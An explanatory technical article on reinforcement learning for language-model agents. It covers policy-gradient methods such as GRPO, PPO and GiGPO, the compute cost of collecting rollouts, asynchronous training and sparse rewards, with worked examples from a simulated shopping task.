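# Online reinforcement learning for language-model agents: why it is costly and unstable, and what advantage-weighted regression changes

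## How a language model is trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Researchers used the method in robotics and game-playing programs long before they applied it to language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date its first large-scale use on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human judgments of its answers. Developers have since applied it to maths problems and code, which a program can check, and then to *agents*. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It issues a command to a tool, such as a browser or code interpreter, reads the result, and continues until the task ends.

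### A shopping agent

An agent might be told to buy a red cotton shirt, size M, for less than 30 dollars from an online shop. It enters a search query, gets a page of results, opens a product, perhaps goes back and opens another, picks a colour and a size, and presses "Buy". The agent receives no score until this last step, when a program compares the purchase with the instruction and returns 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

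*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated store almost exactly like this one, with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowd workers. It also gives a score only at the purchase, but a shirt of the right colour and the wrong size earns partial credit. An attempt counts as a success only if it scores the full 1. Human experts visited 11.3 pages per purchase on average, and 114 in one case.

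A *turn* is one output of the agent together with the shop's reply. A *trajectory* is the complete attempt, from instruction to purchase. The score is the *reward*, written $R$. A reward is *sparse* if it comes only at the end and is mostly zero.

The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. In a situation $s$ (the instruction plus everything that has happened since), it gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. On a results page with three shirts, the policy might give a probability of 0.5 to opening the first, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to the third. *Entropy* measures how spread out these probabilities are; a policy that always opens the first result has an entropy of zero. An action can be a whole command or a single token, the word fragment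 that a language model produces at each step. The formulas below treat each token as an action.

The *value function* $V(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ onward. If the agent ends up with the right shirt in 30 out of 100 attempts starting from that results page, the page has a value of 0.3. Suppose the third shirt is the right one, and opening it raises the chance of success to 0.6. Opening it then has an *advantage* of 0.3, because the action turned out 0.3 better than the value function predicted.

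These terms aren't specific to agents, but an agent's task differs from answering one question in ways that matter for training. When a model answers a question, each new token is added to the text, and the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. In the shop task, the shop's pages are added to the text too. The shop also has its own state (a basket, a stock list), and on a live site the same query can return different results on different days. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* points out that every attempt therefore needs its own isolated copy of the environment, since two agents emptying the same basket would affect each other's results. The training code also has to separate the model's text from the environment's, so that the agent isn't trained to write the shop's pages. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks each token with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if it came from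 the environment, and only tokens marked 1 count in the update.

The reward can also come several turns after the decisions that led to it. If the agent writes a clumsy query on turn 1 and picks the wrong size on turn 7, it receives only a single 0 after turn 8. Working out which decisions led to the score is the problem of *credit assignment*, and training methods differ largely in how they handle it.

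### One training iteration

Most systems keep two running copies of the model, one that generates attempts and one that learns from them. A single iteration goes like this:

1. The system samples a batch of tasks, say sixteen shopping instructions.
2. The generating copy attempts each task, usually several times over. This stage is the *rollout*, and for agents it takes up most of the time.
3. A checking program scores each finished trajectory.
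4. The system turns the scores into advantages.
5. The learning copy changes its weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so.
6. The system copies the new weights back to the generator, and the next iteration starts with fresh attempts.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their comparison method with 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks, so each training step used a batch of 128 complete trajectories. Training runs for hundreds of such steps.

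### The policy gradient

Step 5 rests on one formula. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward that the policy earns. The direction in which to move the weights so as to raise it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ sets the sign and size of that change. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over trajectories, in practice those in the batch.

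In the results-page example, the agent opened the third shirt, which had a probability of 0.2. If we apply a step of size 0.1 directly to the three scores from which the model computes its probabilities, an advantage of +1 raises that shirt's probability from 0.20 to 0.22, and an advantage of −1 lowers it to 0.18. The formula needs only actions that the agent has tried and some estimate of how well they turned out, so nobody has to know the right action.

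REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, uses the raw reward instead of the advantage. The resulting updates are correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the situation, such as the average reward or $V(s)$, removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of the updates.

The formula holds only for data from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the batch is slightly out of date after the first one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that taking many steps on the same batch often produces destructively large changes to the policy. GRPO and PPO, the two methods that dominate language-model training, both add a mechanism to limit such changes.

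### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gets its advantages by comparing attempts at the same task. The generator makes $G$ attempts, they earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and attempt $i$ receives

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

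Suppose the agent tries eight times to buy the red shirt and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38, so a rarer success has a larger effect on the model. If all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. Subtracting the mean compares each attempt with the others at the same task, which keeps easy tasks from dominating hard ones, and dividing by the standard deviation puts all tasks on a similar scale.

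Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same $\hat A_i$. These advantages go into the objective that the update maximises:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)}{G\,T_i}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$, and

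$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

is the *importance ratio*: the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. It corrects for the batch being out of date, because a token that the current policy would produce twice as often ought to count twice as much.

Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an old probability of 0.20 for opening the third shirt, a positive advantage stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.24, and a negative one stops pushing it down once it drops below 0.16. The formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that it can still correct a bad action whose probability has risen. If that probability has reached 0.30, the unclipped term is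 smaller, so the update still pushes it down. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The method scored 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The networks were tiny, so the gap may not be the same size for language models.

The last term uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. The coefficient $\beta$, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, sets the strength of the penalty.

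Clipping has no effect in some runs. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update before sampling again. The ratio is then exactly 1 at the update, so the method reduces to the plain policy gradient with group-normalised advantages and the KL penalty.

### PPO and its critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method of Schulman and colleagues, uses the same ratio and the same clipping. It differs in where the advantages come from. PPO trains a second network, the *critic* $V_\phi$, to predict the eventual reward from each situation, and measures every action against that prediction:

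$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step $t$ except the last. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards when it is below 1, but for language models it is usually 1. The term $\delta_t$ is the change in expected reward across one action. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the changes at later steps count toward $\hat A_t$. At $\lambda = 0$, $\hat A_t$ relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, and at $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual outcome instead.

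A failed purchase shows the difference. The agent opens the right shirt, picks size L by mistake, and buys it.

| Action | Value before | Value after | PPO advantage, λ = 0 | PPO advantage, λ = 1 | GRPO advantage (2 of 8 succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right shirt | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.58 |
| Select size L | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.58 |
| Press "Buy" | 0.1 | 0 (final reward) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.58 |

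GRPO penalises a good click in a failed attempt as heavily as a bad one, and relies on averaging over other attempts to correct this. A critic can identify the choice of the wrong size as the mistake if its estimates are accurate, but otherwise its scores for each click are noise.

The critic also roughly doubles the memory that training needs, as Hou and colleagues note, because it is typically another copy of the language model. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason most developers dropped the critic. The other is that a model can attempt the same question many times with little compute, so a group average can replace the critic. This second reason weakens as attempts get longer. The Chinese company Z.ai went back from GRPO to PPO with a critic for its large open model GLM-5.2. Wolfe quotes the developers' explanation that they had to cut very long attempts into pieces, and different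 attempts at one task yielded different numbers of pieces, which made group comparison awkward.

Measurements also suggest that a properly trained critic seems to be worth having for long tasks, though its advantage is small. Hou and colleagues trained a model that initially solved 23.0% of software repair tasks. GRPO with their improved clipping raised this to 27.0%, and their critic-based method, whose critic was first trained on a large body of data, raised it to 29.8%. Bai and colleagues left out that initial critic training, and at the start their critic predicted rewards worse than a constant guess would have. Their critic-based method trailed GRPO on single-answer maths by 11.1 percentage points after 200 steps and by 1.7 after 500. On maths with a code interpreter over many turns, it was 6.0 points behind at step 100 and 1.4 ahead at step 500. In the four-environment comparison that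 Wolfe describes, GRPO did best on most tasks and PPO did best on WebShop, again with small differences.

### Where the data comes from

The model, or mixture of models, that produced the training data is the *behaviour policy*. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) classify methods by how the behaviour policy relates to the model being trained. In *on-policy* learning the two are the same, so a shopping agent learns only from attempts by its current version. *Off-policy* learning also uses attempts by older versions or other models, while new attempts are still being collected. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses only a fixed record, such as last year's log of shopping sessions and their scores, and the agent does not interact with the shop until training is over.

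PPO and GRPO count as on-policy even though they use an importance ratio. Yang and colleagues explain that the ratio corrects only for the small drift in the policy within one iteration; the system samples trajectories, uses them for a few steps and discards them. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy is less clear when generation and learning run at the same time, as they now do in many agent systems. A trajectory may then reach the learner several updates late, and this number of updates is called its *staleness*. In the system that Bai and colleagues studied, the weights can change in the middle of an attempt, so that one version of the model writes the search query and a later one presses "Buy".

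Supervised imitation raises the probability of every recorded action, whether it came from a person or a stronger model. It uses no rewards, so it belongs to none of these categories. Agent training normally begins with imitation. Yao and colleagues trained their shopping agent on about a thousand human demonstrations before any reinforcement learning. Without that stage, the agent did worse than a fixed rule that searched for the instruction text and bought the first result. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a round of imitation before GRPO added 20.7 percentage points to the success rate on simulated household tasks.

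*DeepSeekMath* gives some idea of how much fresh data helps by comparing two training runs. Both trained a model to imitate only correct answers, a procedure known as *filtered behaviour cloning*. One run used answers from the starting model, while the other used answers from the current model as it changed during training. The runs performed about equally well early on, when the two sources were still nearly identical, but the run with fresh answers later performed clearly better.

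The same paper writes each of these methods as a sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over a set of recorded tokens, with each term multiplied by a coefficient. For imitation, the coefficient is always 1. Filtered behaviour cloning uses 1 for successes and 0 for failures. PPO and GRPO use the advantage (times the ratio), which can be negative, so the update can make some actions less likely. Advantage-weighted regression uses the exponential of the advantage, which is never negative, so the model still imitates poor actions, but very weakly.

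## Why collecting attempts dominates the cost

Training works better on fresh attempts, but collecting them takes more resources than any other part of training. To get one trajectory, the system starts an environment, runs the agent through dozens of turns and scores the result. It then uses the trajectory for one or a few updates and discards it.

### One iteration, stage by stage

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, and reports how long each stage of an iteration takes. The test run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair tasks with 32 GPUs. An iteration took 366 seconds on average when nothing failed.

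| Stage | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the environments | 53 s | 14.6% |
| Generation by the model | 197 s | 53.8% |
| Tool calls, scoring and other overhead | 31 s | 8.5% |
| Gradient update | 84 s | 23.1% |

Each attempt at a repair task needs its own container, an isolated environment with the right code and software. The system downloads a disk image before launching each container, and when hundreds download at once, they can saturate the network and some time out. The average iteration time rose to 513 seconds when there were timeouts, and Gao and colleagues report that starting environments took 78% of rollout time. (Their chart shows the 78% as a share of the whole iteration, which would be about 400 seconds.) In production, such failures affected about one iteration in ten, a rate that would add only about 4% to the total time of the test run. The developers later stored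 copies of the images closer to the machines, and more than 99.99% of starts then succeeded.

On each turn, the model reads the text so far and writes its next output. A GPU can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Reading still adds up, because an agent's history grows with every page or file it opens. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes another system from the same group, reports that reading accounted for 77% to 86% of the tokens its models processed. Most systems therefore keep the intermediate results of earlier turns in GPU memory, so the model only has to read the newest reply. On 8 GPUs, this made the rollout up to 3.4 times faster.

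Tool calls add delays because the agent can't choose its next action until it has seen the reply. If each call takes two seconds, an attempt with 40 calls spends 80 seconds waiting. In *ProRL Agent*, which describes a rollout system from NVIDIA, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that with many attempts running at once, these delays can exceed the time the model spends generating. Scoring takes a few milliseconds if a program only compares two values, as in the shopping task, but several minutes if the program has to run all the tests of a software project. Some tasks need a second language model as a judge. In one RollArt test, Gao and colleagues reserved four GPUs for such a judge, which used only 7.4% of their capacity on average.

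After the update, the system has to copy the new weights to the generators. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights are 61 gigabytes, and copying them took 9 seconds over a fast link between GPU clusters and 30 seconds over ordinary Ethernet.

Rollouts also took most of the time in other measurements. In the ROSE tests, they took over 70% of training time when Gao and colleagues ran 8- and 32-billion-parameter models on 16 GPUs, using a grid game and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) measured about 95% on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model. They made eight attempts per task with up to 30 turns each, so a single task could need 240 calls to the model. They also used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Because the hardware, software and training method all differ between these tests,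 we can infer little about the tasks from the gap between 70% and 95%.

Which stage takes longer depends heavily on the length of the attempts, though. *Libra* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) varied the output length of a 32-billion-parameter model, using 32 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. At 1,000 tokens, the rollout took 30 seconds and the update took 135. At 32,000 tokens, the rollout took 2,850 seconds and the update took 527. Collecting attempts therefore dominates when they are long, as an agent's usually are, but the update can be slower for short answers. In one run, the average length grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model learned, and the rollout gradually became the slower stage.

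### The slowest attempts

In the simplest systems, the update can't start until the last attempt in the batch has finished. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, express this as a formula. In slightly different notation, the time for a rollout is

$$T_{\text{rollout}} = \max_i \left(q_i + T_i\, c\, \alpha_i + w_i\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the time attempt $i$ spends queuing for a GPU, $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model writes in it, and $w_i$ is the time it spends waiting for tools. The time per token is $c$ when the attempt has a GPU to itself, and $\alpha_i$ is the slowdown from sharing the GPU with other attempts. Because the formula takes a maximum, making the typical attempt faster doesn't help if the slowest one stays the same.

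The slowest attempt is often much slower than the rest. In the Heddle measurements, it took over four times as long as the median. In the ROSE tests, three quarters of attempts finished within the first 30% of the rollout. Many GPUs then have little to do until the rollout ends. Chen and colleagues found that the longest 10% of attempts accounted for over half of total rollout time when a 14-billion-parameter model worked on software repairs.

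The paper traces differences in the length of attempts to what the tools return. One attempt made 8 tool calls, got short replies and ended after 7,363 tokens. Another made 9 calls but received far more text and reached 21,220 tokens. In two others, tool calls failed and the agent kept diagnosing errors and trying again, making 46 and 50 calls before hitting the limit of 40,960 tokens. Successful attempts tended to be shorter, and failed ones clustered among the longest, so much of the computing time goes to attempts that earn a reward of zero.

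It's hard to tell in advance which attempts will be slow, since two attempts at the same task can start with similar code and diverge when one fails a test. Heddle uses a small language model to re-estimate each attempt's remaining length after every step. It then gives priority in the queue and more GPUs to the attempts predicted to be longest. Zhang and colleagues report that Heddle achieves up to 2.5 times the rollout throughput of earlier systems. This kind of scheduling leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but it requires a prediction model and more complicated software.

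### Short-lived data

Trajectories go out of date quickly because the policy gradient formula holds only for data from the current policy. If the shopping agent learns to write better queries, its old trajectories will contain results pages it would now rarely see, and few examples of what to do on the pages its new queries bring up.

Clipping also limits how much each attempt can be reused. Once the probability of a good action has reached the limit, more passes over the same attempt can't raise it further. To keep improving, the agent has to make new attempts with its updated policy.

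In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate desktop and web applications from screenshots. Each batch contained 16 attempts at each of 128 tasks, or 2,048 trajectories, and the learner went through it once. A full run of 1,000 steps therefore used about two million trajectories, each with up to 100 turns. The training set had 10,858 tasks, so each came up about twelve times on average, with new attempts every time. By comparison, the round of imitation before reinforcement learning used 3,578 trajectories from a stronger model.

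Some methods collect more attempts than they train on. They discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, since these have no effect on the model, and keep sampling until the batch is full. In one ROSE test, a single step needed up to 5.7 times as many attempts as the batch size.

### What a full run costs

Wang and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The table shows the cost of each run and the score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks.

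| | 35-billion-parameter model | 397-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 192 | 512 |
| Duration | about 5 days | about 5 days |
| GPU-hours | about 23,040 | about 61,440 |
| Score before and after | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |

Averaged over two million trajectories, this is about 40 GPU-seconds per trajectory for the smaller model and 108 for the larger one, including the updates. The larger model has eleven times as many parameters but used only 2.7 times as much GPU time. One likely reason is that both models use only part of their weights for each token, 3 billion parameters for the smaller model and 17 billion for the larger. The scores come from single runs because repeating them would have been too expensive.

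GPU-hours don't include the environments the agents worked in. These ran on a pool of 2,000 virtual machines, which comes to 240,000 machine-hours over five days. Wang and colleagues write that the machines were busy over 75% of the time and that rollout latency was not the bottleneck. But in the next passage they write that rollout dominated the cost and that the trainer was comparatively idle while it waited for attempts to finish.

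Taken literally, these statements conflict, since a trainer that waits for attempts is waiting for the rollout. The first comes from a passage about virtual machines, so it may only mean that attempts rarely had to queue for a machine. Each attempt could still take minutes to complete. On this reading, which the paper doesn't state explicitly, the rollout did limit the speed of training, though not because machines were scarce. The GPUs were also split evenly between generation and training, so half of the GPU-hours went to training, which was often waiting for attempts.

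Giving more GPUs to generation reduces this waste but may not remove it. Gao and colleagues used RollArt for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Alibaba's coding product Qoder. The run used about half a million GPU-hours, eight times as many as the larger CUA-Gym run. They assigned five GPUs to generation for every one assigned to training. The trainer still spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough trajectories, and the longest iteration took an hour and a half.

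### Separate machines for rollout and training

Rollout and training use hardware differently. The rollout starts containers, keeps hundreds of tool sessions open and generates text on GPUs between tool calls. Training needs many GPUs with fast connections, all working on the same calculation. ProRL Agent therefore runs the rollout as a separate service. The trainer sends it a task over the network and gets back a finished trajectory with a score. Within the service, separate pools of workers start environments, run agents and score results, so a slow test suite doesn't stop new attempts from starting.

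Developers can also choose different chips for different tasks. Gao and colleagues compared two H800 GPUs, which calculate quickly, with six H20 GPUs, which cost about the same in total and have more memory bandwidth. The H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s on a game with many short turns, where the model mostly reads. On maths problems with long answers, where it mostly writes, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s.

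The drawback is that weights must be sent between clusters after every update. In the full RollArt system, sending a 32-billion-parameter model to the generators and loading it took 157 seconds. RollArt hid most of this time by transferring weights while the rollout continued, which left a delay of 9.6 seconds. ROSE borrows spare capacity on GPUs that are serving a company's customers, and these may be in another data centre. It sends only the weights that have changed. Over 95% stay the same in a typical update, so the transfer takes less than 20 seconds even over a slow link.

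If the rollout and the update run on separate machines but take turns, one group of GPUs is idle whenever the other is working.

### Asynchronous collection

The usual solution is to generate the next batch while the learner trains on the last one. Suppose a rollout takes three minutes and an update takes one. The generators start with version 0 of the weights, and each update produces the next version.

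| Minutes | Taking turns: generators | Taking turns: learner | Asynchronous: generators | Asynchronous: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Batch 1, version 0 | Idle | Batch 1, version 0 | Idle |
| 3–4 | Idle | Batch 1 → version 1 | Batch 2, version 0 | Batch 1 → version 1 |
| 4–6 | Batch 2, version 1 | Idle | Batch 2, version 0 | Idle |
| 6–7 | Batch 2, version 1 | Idle | Batch 3, version 1 | Batch 2 → version 2 |
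| 7–8 | Idle | Batch 2 → version 2 | Batch 3, version 1 | Idle |

The asynchronous system's generators never stop, so it finishes an update every three minutes instead of every four. But every batch after the first is one version stale. For example, version 0 generates batch 2, and the learner is at version 1 by the time it trains on that batch. The learner is still idle for two minutes out of three, so the developers could move some of its GPUs to generation.

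In this simple scheme, the generators still have to wait for the slowest attempt in each batch. RollArt avoids this by starting an update as soon as enough finished attempts are ready. When new weights arrive, the generators pause, load them and continue the unfinished attempts. Before continuing, they have to reprocess each attempt's history, because the stored intermediate results came from the old weights. A slow attempt may therefore contain parts generated by several versions of the model.

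Without a limit, slow attempts could become very stale. RollArt aborts any attempt that started more than $\alpha$ versions ago, so a larger $\alpha$ wastes fewer attempts but allows older data. Gao and colleagues tested this on a mix of agent tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the simple scheme made each step 1.52 times faster than taking turns, and RollArt with $\alpha = 1$ made it 2.05 times faster, partly because it also matched tasks to chips. Raising $\alpha$ to as much as 6 made steps at most another 1.22 times faster, so most of the speedup came from the first step of staleness. With $\alpha = 2$, the model improved faster at first but took longer to reach high scores. CUA-Gym allowed up to four steps of staleness.

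Stale data can destabilise training, and asynchronous collection can also change which attempts the model learns from. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *WAR* that quick attempts finish first, so early batches contain too many of them. They prefer to alternate collection with training and speed up the rollout itself. When the GPUs have spare capacity, their system copies likely continuations from earlier attempts and has the model check several tokens at once. When the GPUs are busy, it tries to send each attempt back to the GPU that already stores its history. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, this raised rollout throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. That is a smaller improvement than RollArt's but avoids stale data, though the comparison is rough because the two results come from different tasks and baselines.

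### Stopping attempts early

A system can also start more attempts than it needs and stop the rest once it has enough. RollArt made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast this way on maths problems. CUA-Gym aims for 20 attempts per task and keeps the first 16 valid ones, which also protects it against crashes and malformed outputs.

Dropping the unfinished attempts wastes some computing time and can bias the data. Suppose 10 of 20 attempts would succeed and the four slowest would all fail. The 16 that finish first would have a success rate of 62.5% instead of 50%. GRPO would then give each success a smaller advantage than it would with all 20 attempts, and the four slow failures would have no effect on the model.

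Zhai and Wang instead stop whole groups that will probably end with equal rewards and so give the model nothing to learn from. After ten turns, their method compares the attempts in each group. For each pair, it counts the fewest actions it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, the attempts are nearly identical and the system abandons the group.

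Across four training runs on ALFWorld, this rule saved 10.7% of the total time. Success on 50 held-out tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher on average, so the rule did no visible harm. In a separate test on 100 recorded groups, it would have stopped 21, and 17 of those ended with equal rewards. In the other four, the agent was searching drawers one after another, so the attempts looked alike after ten turns even though some later succeeded and others failed.

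## Sparse and noisy rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt at it earns the same reward. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and all of them succeed with probability $p^G$. The group therefore contains both successes and failures with probability

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

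### Rare successes

The table gives this probability for groups of eight. The last column shows how much information, in bits, the learner gets from the outcome of one attempt. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Chance of success $p$ | Mixed groups ($G = 8$) | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |
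| 0.1 | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.47 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, the system needs about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to get one mixed group. Groups of 64 would be mixed 47% of the time, but each requires eight times as many attempts.

The information in the last column is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is low when successes are rare because most attempts then end in a predictable failure. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that one attempt at a household task in ALFWorld can take 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens. At a 1% success rate, the learner gets an average of 0.08 bits of information about all of those tokens combined.

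Long tasks have low success rates even when the agent is good at each step. If it takes the right action 95% of the time and all 50 steps have to be right, it succeeds in $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of its attempts. With 100 steps, the rate falls to 0.6%. Real tasks are usually more forgiving, since a shopping agent that opens the wrong product can go back.

When a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, a rare success still produces a fairly strong update. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that the GRPO update is largest when half the attempts succeed, assuming that all successes push the weights in one direction and all failures in another. The size of the update then depends on the sum of the positive advantages, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ for $k$ successes in $G$ attempts. With eight attempts, this is 4 for four successes and 2.65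 for one. A single success therefore gives about two thirds of the maximum, so the main problem with sparse rewards is the number of attempts needed to get one.

Some tasks can be too hard while others are already too easy. Zhai and Wang recorded 100 groups of eight on ALFWorld, of which 25 contained only failures, 14 only successes and 61 both. If all tasks were equally difficult, 25 all-failure groups would imply a success rate of about 16%, at which a group of eight successes would almost never occur.

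In Zhai and Wang's training runs, every attempt got the same reward in about 40% of groups. The advantages in these groups are zero, but the code still includes them when it averages over the batch, so they also weaken the update from the other groups. If 40% of the advantages are zero, the average gradient is 60% of what it would be without them. Stopping near-identical groups early lowered the share to about 28%, which should make the gradient 1.2 times as large. Zhai and Wang measured a factor of 1.16.

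The share of near-zero advantages can also grow as the agent improves, since a more predictable policy makes the same choice in all its attempts. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent and scored each of its actions against a reference. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL penalty is left to change the model, and it pulls the model back toward the reference model.

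Their remedy adds two imaginary attempts to each group, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. If eight real attempts fail, the mean of the ten rewards is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.33 before further scaling. The model becomes less likely to repeat what it tried, but it still gets no information about what would work. The agent's success in situations with missing or misleading evidence rose from 13.9% to 80.2%. However, the training also included a round of imitation and an extra reward for consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions, so the gain is weak evidence for the effect of the imaginary attempts alone.

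### Credit for individual turns

Even in a mixed group, GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, so it needs many attempts to separate good actions from bad ones. It needs more when an action has a smaller effect on success. If a click raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, about 20 attempts with the click and 20 without it are enough for the difference in success rates to reach two standard errors. If the click raises the chance from 30% to 35%, the same test takes about 700 of each. A long task can contain dozens of decisions with effects this small.

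Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, add that turns contribute unequally to the outcome and that unpredictable replies from the environment make group averages noisier. They suspect that assigning every turn the same advantage makes the model overtrain on easy turns. Several methods therefore try to score turns separately.

#### Comparing actions from the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state. For example, several attempts may reach the same results page, or one attempt may return to it after opening the wrong product. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), a method developed by Feng and colleagues, collects all the actions taken on that page and compares what happened after each.

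For each action, it first computes the *discounted return*, the sum of later rewards with less weight on those further away:

$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

The step advantage $A^S$ is then the action's return minus the average return of all actions taken from the same state. One version of the method also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. The final advantage is $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, where $A^E$ is the usual advantage of the whole attempt and $\omega$ is a weight that Feng and colleagues set to 1.

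Suppose there are two attempts at buying the red shirt. In one, the agent opens the wrong shirt, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In the other, it moves to the next page of results and never finds the shirt. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no division by the standard deviation, the actions on the results page get these scores:

| Action | Return | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
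| Open the wrong shirt | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Open the right shirt | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.5 | +0.85 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.5 | −1.10 |

GiGPO ranks the actions correctly, whereas GRPO would give the same score to opening either shirt. However, opening the wrong shirt still gets a large positive advantage because the agent recovered, and it scores lower than opening the right one only because of the discount.

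The comparison requires no extra attempts and added about half a second to an iteration of 363 seconds. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised success from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to as much as 75.2% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. More than 65% of states in ALFWorld appeared more than once. Many early repeats came from agents going in circles. Later, most states appeared six to eight times, which suggests that all eight attempts took much the same route, leaving fewer different actions to compare.

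In the *ARLArena* comparison, Wang and colleagues confirmed the gain on ALFWorld, where GiGPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 62.4% to 81.1%. On WebShop, GiGPO scored 56.6%, slightly below GRPO's 57.7%.

GiGPO depends on finding matching states. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between pages can make it miss a match, and note that without any matches the method is the same as GRPO. On research tasks, though, it sometimes did worse than GRPO. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. The untrained model answered 23.4% correctly. GRPO raised this to 34.3%, while GiGPO lowered it to 13.3%.

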